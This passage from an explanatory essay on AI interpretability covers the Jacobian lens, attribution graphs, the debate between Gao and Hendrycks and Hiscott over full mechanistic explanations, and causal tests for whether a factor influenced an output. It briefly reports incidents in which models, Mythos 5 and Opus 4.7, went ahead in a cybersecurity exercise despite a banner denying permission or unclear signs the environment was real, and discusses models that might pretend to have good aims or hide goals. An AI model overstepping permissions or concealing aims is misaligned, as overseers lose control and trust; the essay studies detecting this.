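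Golden, in an online comment, notes that for some simple networks, the Jacobian for a single input captures the whole calculation. These networks consist only of linear layers with no constant terms and of functions that set negative numbers to zero. For them,

$$f(x) = x\, J(x)$$

holds exactly. Language models also have attention and normalization, so the formula does not carry over to them. Even where it holds, it gives a table of numbers that someone still has to interpret.

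Golden's comment also distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms. The Jacobian lens finds variables, so it might show "Texas" at a middle layer of the Dallas prompt, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Attribution graphs are meant to show such steps, but unexplained errors and fixed attention leave gaps in them.

The basic lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Some token positions also distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce this distortion by grouping similar vectors, calculating a separate table for each group, and mostly discarding the groups that give poor results. They also filter out spurious words. In their tests, the new version more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

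### The argument over full explanations

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal of understanding mechanisms. Gao argues that this understanding is most useful when different explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model may behave well because it has good aims or because it is pretending to have them. Gao compares this to a programmer switching from printing a few values to using a debugger, and discovering mistaken assumptions that nobody had thought to check. Gao also expects researchers who know why a safety method works to be better at predicting whether it will work on future models.

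The Mythos 5 incident illustrates Gao's first point. The model may have believed it was in a simulation, or it may have had doubts it didn't write down. Either could have produced the same transcript, and the available tools could not show which one did.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the goal earlier that year in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They see a large network as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour may not reduce to a short description of its parts. They want researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that represent something like honesty, and looking at smaller parts only where this helps.

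Results from very small networks support Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that a full account of a large model is not feasible. ARC could not fully explain even a model with 432 parameters, and readable neurons make a large model's parts easier to describe, but not the way they combine. A full account is still needed, even if it is hard to get. If Gao is right about what it would provide and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that it is out of reach, some questions about models will go unanswered.

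DeepMind's team has changed its plan, but its position is moderate. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues say that more researchers who share their goals should take the pragmatic approach "on the margin", which leaves room for others to keep working on full explanations.

### Whether something mattered, and whether anything else did

To find out whether a particular thing c influenced an output y, researchers can change c, keep everything else the same, and compare the probabilities:

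$$\Delta_c = p(y \mid c) - p(y \mid c \text{ changed})$$

If the difference is large and the change affected nothing else, then c mattered, even if no one knows much about the rest of the model. The banner that denied permission lowered Opus 4.7's rate of going ahead by 46 percentage points.

Showing that c did not matter is harder. Mythos 5 carried on as before when the investigators added signs that the internet was real, but those signs may just have been too weak, since a single unambiguous sentence stopped it from using the original route.

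Showing that nothing else mattered is harder still, because finding more influences does not show that none remain. Developers would have to show that the difference is small for every other part of the model and for every combination of those parts, since one part can compensate for another, as the backup heads did in the name circuit.

Many safety questions are about whether a model had any aim besides the apparent one. A partial explanation can be enough to tell whether the model suspected a test, because that is a single influence. It is not enough to establish that the model was only trying to solve the exercise, because that requires ruling out every other aim. Anthropic found no evidence of other goals in the incidents, which is reassuring because the investigators read the transcripts closely and the actions they describe served the exercise. But an aim that never showed in the text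 could lie in the part of the model that investigators can't describe with internal tools.

Developers can still test for particular aims and triggers one at a time, if someone thinks of them. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no intended solution within its scope.
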